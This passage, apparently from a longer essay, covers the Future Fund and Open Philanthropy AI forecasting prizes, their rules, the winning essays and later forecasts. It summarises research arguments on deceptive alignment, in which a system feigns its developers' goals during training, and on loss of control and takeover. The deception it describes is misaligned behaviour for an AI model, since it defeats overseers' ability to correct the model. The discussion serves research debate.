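Prizes can also influence the people who enter. One commenter planned to work out his own view before looking at the thresholds, because he expected the money to affect his reasoning. Another worried that people would write forecasts instead of working on solutions. An entrant called porby was more positive in the comments on Schukraft's later announcement. He said he would almost certainly not have written his entry without the prize, and would have spent that week on business unrelated to AI. But when he saw a different prize, he noticed a reason to hold back information so that his entry would look more original, though he published the information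 anyway.

### The collapse of FTX

The contest had about six weeks left when FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, added a note that it now seemed very unlikely that anyone would receive a prize. There is no sign that the fund ever paid one. The judges never announced a winner and the superforecaster panel never gave a verdict, so nobody knows whether the fund would have paid $1.5 million to someone who showed that its estimate was wrong.

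Some entrants had already done a lot of work. In *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?*, Arel (2022) wrote that he had spent a couple of weeks on the arguments about AI risk and had planned to spend five more. On 21 November, Open Philanthropy announced a replacement contest, which was to have a smaller prize pool and different judges. It later confirmed that it would accept anything first published since the day the Future Fund's contest opened, so that work like his would still be eligible.

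### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy (2023) asked for the probability that AGI is developed by January 2043, and for the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe from losing control of an AGI system, given that AGI is developed by 2070. Both questions were very close to the Future Fund's. Open Philanthropy defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at about human cost or less.

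It also published the range of its judges' credences.

| Question | Future Fund, 2022 | Open Philanthropy's judges, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | about 10% to 45% |
| Catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | about 5% to 50% |

The judges' estimates ranged from 5% for the most optimistic to 50% for the most pessimistic. Moving a judge from the lowest estimate to the highest would take a Bayes factor of 19, more than the 17 that would have earned the Future Fund's top award for raising its estimate. A funder whose staff differ this much doesn't really have a single estimate for an essay to change.

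Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* required judges to score each essay from 0 to 10 on two criteria. The first, how far the essay uncovered considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, carried two-thirds of the weight. The second, how far it clarified the underlying concepts, carried one-third. An essay could score well on the first criterion without changing a judge's central estimate, for instance by changing how probable the judge thought an especially early AGI was. The contest had no thresholds for how much an essay had to change beliefs, so the six best would share $225,000 even if their effect was small.

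These rules addressed several objections to the earlier contest. One or two judges would read every entry without knowing its author and forward all those made in good faith. Others would choose at least 24 finalists, and up to eight judges would pick the winners. Entrants didn't have to post on a forum, and anyone who had started in September 2022 had eight months to finish.

The rules did less to address the conflict of interest. All the judges were employees or contractors of Open Philanthropy, including some from its global health side, and no independent panel could overrule them. Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that entrants wouldn't write to suit one judge's known beliefs, but this also made it harder for entrants to find out what the judges were unsure about.

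The contest received 135 entries. If each had the same chance, the expected winnings were about $1,700 per entry. That would be very poor pay for the seven weeks Arel had planned to spend on an essay. The prizes better suited people who already wanted to write or had most of an argument ready.

### The winning essays

All six winners argued for a lower risk or a later date for AGI than the judges expected. Five of the six were about risk, which disappointed Ted Sanders, an entrant who had written about dates and expected a more even split.

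Halperin, Mazlish and Chow (2023) won one of the two first prizes, worth $50,000, for *AGI and the EMH*. They argued that financial markets don't expect transformative AI in the next 30 years. Their evidence was the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to kill them. The same is true if they expect it to make them rich, because a dollar will matter less to them later than it does today. Lenders would therefore demand a high real interest rate in either case.

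A standard approximation in economics treats the real interest rate as the sum of people's impatience, the yearly chance that they won't live to spend the money, and a multiple of the growth they expect. For example, impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and a multiple of one give a rate of 3%. The rate would rise to 31% if people expected growth of 30% a year, or to 13% if they expected 2% growth and a 10% yearly risk of extinction. Actual real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Halperin and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in that period or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

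Several readers thought the second possibility was obviously right. Daniel Eth found it unbelievably obvious that markets weren't expecting AGI, since analysts hardly ever mentioned it and AI shares would otherwise have cost much more. He couldn't see what the judges had learned. Sanders replied that investors have strong financial reasons to be right, so their indifference was at least some evidence that AGI would arrive later.

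That evidence is weaker than it would be on most questions, because investors don't have much incentive to correct the price. Those who bet correctly on an AI catastrophe would not live to spend their winnings, and those who bet correctly on extreme abundance would be paid when money hardly mattered. Matthew Barnett added that the prediction itself might be wrong. If news of powerful AI made people more eager to invest, because they expected to live longer or feared being left behind, they would lend more and interest rates could fall.

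The other first prize went to *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023), which disputes a popular analogy between human evolution and AI training. Evolution shaped the human brain slowly, but human abilities then grew very quickly by evolutionary standards. Some researchers expect a similar "sharp left turn" in AI, in which training creates something inside the system that learns much faster than the training process itself. Pope argued that human abilities took off because people began to pass on much more of what they knew, whereas for most of evolutionary history nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. AI training already keeps what the system learns, so in Pope's view it has no such bottleneck whose removal could cause a comparable jump.

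If Pope is right, one reason for expecting a sudden loss of control disappears. But AI could still improve quickly for reasons unrelated to evolution, or escape control without a sudden jump.

David Wheaton won $37,500 for *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. A deceptively aligned system pretends to share its developers' goals during training so that it can pursue different ones later. To do this, it needs long-term goals of its own and an understanding that it is in training. Wheaton argued that a system would probably understand its developers' intended goal before it had either, and that training would by then have made that goal its own. His argument depends on the order in which a system learns these things, which researchers can partly study in real systems. The argument mainly bears on Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones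 that look attractive.

Zach Freitas-Groff won the same amount for *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover: Some Reference Class-Based Priors*. He looked for groups of past events that resemble the arrival of AGI and asked how often they ended in catastrophe or a takeover. The result is a starting point that should then be adjusted for how AI differs from those events. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such comparisons applies here.

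Michael Cohen won one of the two $25,000 third prizes for *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. An imitation learner predicts what a person would do and then does it. Since an ordinary person wouldn't take over the world, an accurate imitation of one shouldn't either. Cohen's conclusion covers only one way of building AI, so a funder that thought developers would prefer systems that pursue goals could accept it and still expect a high risk.

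The other third prize went to Bates, whose estimate of 1.6% came from survey answers about the steps of Carlsmith's argument. Zach Stein-Perlman noted that the ordinary mean of the same results was 9.7%. Bates had used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives much more weight to low answers. On the Future Fund's scale, the choice of average would have decided whether he won a large prize, because 1.6% is below the 3% threshold for $1.5 million, while 9.7% is above the 7% threshold for $500,000.

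Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean because, he said, it has the best record in forecasts of complex events. One extreme answer can also dominate the ordinary mean, which is about 5% if nine experts say 0.1% and one says 50%. His own objection was that Bates had treated each person's answers to the different steps as independent. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to make safe may also expect it to do more damage, and mixing different people's answers loses that connection. Sevilla would have calculated each person's overall estimate first and then averaged those.

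Along with the winners, Schukraft announced a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for its tournament, more than the prize for any essay.

### Did the essays change anything?

Readers asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views. Schukraft replied that the organisation had no single view, and that even the judges had not changed their minds "a ton". He thought it unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical than the judges, because the contest was meant to find the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's views.

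That explains less than it seems to, because someone who put the risk at 80% would also have been challenging a panel whose highest estimate was about 50%. The judges may already have known the best arguments for a high risk, so that only sceptics could tell them anything new. Or the sceptics may have written better essays. Either way, the judges gave every prize to sceptics, although critics would expect them to favour high estimates.

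The judges warned that they didn't endorse every claim in the winning entries, and that in some cases they had liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. They didn't say which arguments these were. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had written a rebuttal of the essay on interest rates, thought the omission would waste much of the effort on both sides, because nobody could tell which points had persuaded the judges. Another reader, Shay Ben Moshe, asked whether any entry had changed a judge's central estimate. No answer appears in the discussion, and Open Philanthropy published no revised probabilities with the results.

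The funder's spending on AI safety kept growing after the prize, so its later grants give no sign that the winning essays lowered its concern. That growth had other causes, so it doesn't show that the essays failed to persuade anyone. But there is no known example of a prize lowering a funder's estimate and, as a result, its AI budget.

The six essays and the Forecasting Research Institute received a total of $300,000 for work that mostly pointed towards lower risk. By early 2025 Open Philanthropy had spent more than $450 million on reducing risks from AI, about 1,500 times as much. It is reasonable to spend most of the money on the problem if the problem is real, and a good critique can be cheap to produce. Still, as titotal argued, a prize can't match a salary, and an entrant had only about a 4% chance of winning a prize.

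Some prizes reward arguments for only one conclusion. The AI Safety Arguments Competition offered $20,000 in 2022 for short arguments that would convince policymakers, technology executives and machine-learning researchers that AI safety is important. An excellent argument that the risk was negligible could not have won. Such a contest may be useful for outreach if the organisers are already sure of their conclusion, but it can't help them find out whether they are wrong. The competition was also small; Open Philanthropy paid 15 times as much for challenges to its own views.

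### The same questions in 2026

AGI forecasts have moved in the opposite direction to the one argued for in the winning essay on dates. In July 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032. If Beckstead had adopted that forecast, he would have put the probability of AGI by 2043 above 50%, which is past the 45% threshold for a $500,000 prize. The comparison is only approximate because Metaculus and the prize define AGI differently.

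The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a slower forecast. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, a median date of 2050. Together these imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. Beckstead's description of his own forecast implies about 26% by 2050, so even this more cautious group now gives a higher probability than his, on a demanding definition of AGI.

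None of this refutes Halperin and colleagues, who had allowed that markets might be wrong. Sanders suggested another way to infer investors' expectations. He calculated that if a leading AI company had a 10% chance of capturing 10% of the gains from doubling the world economy for ten years, it should be worth about $10 trillion. In 2023 no AI company was close. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By Sanders's measure, investors have become much more optimistic about AI, but this valuation is still only about a seventh of what he calculated such a chance would justify.
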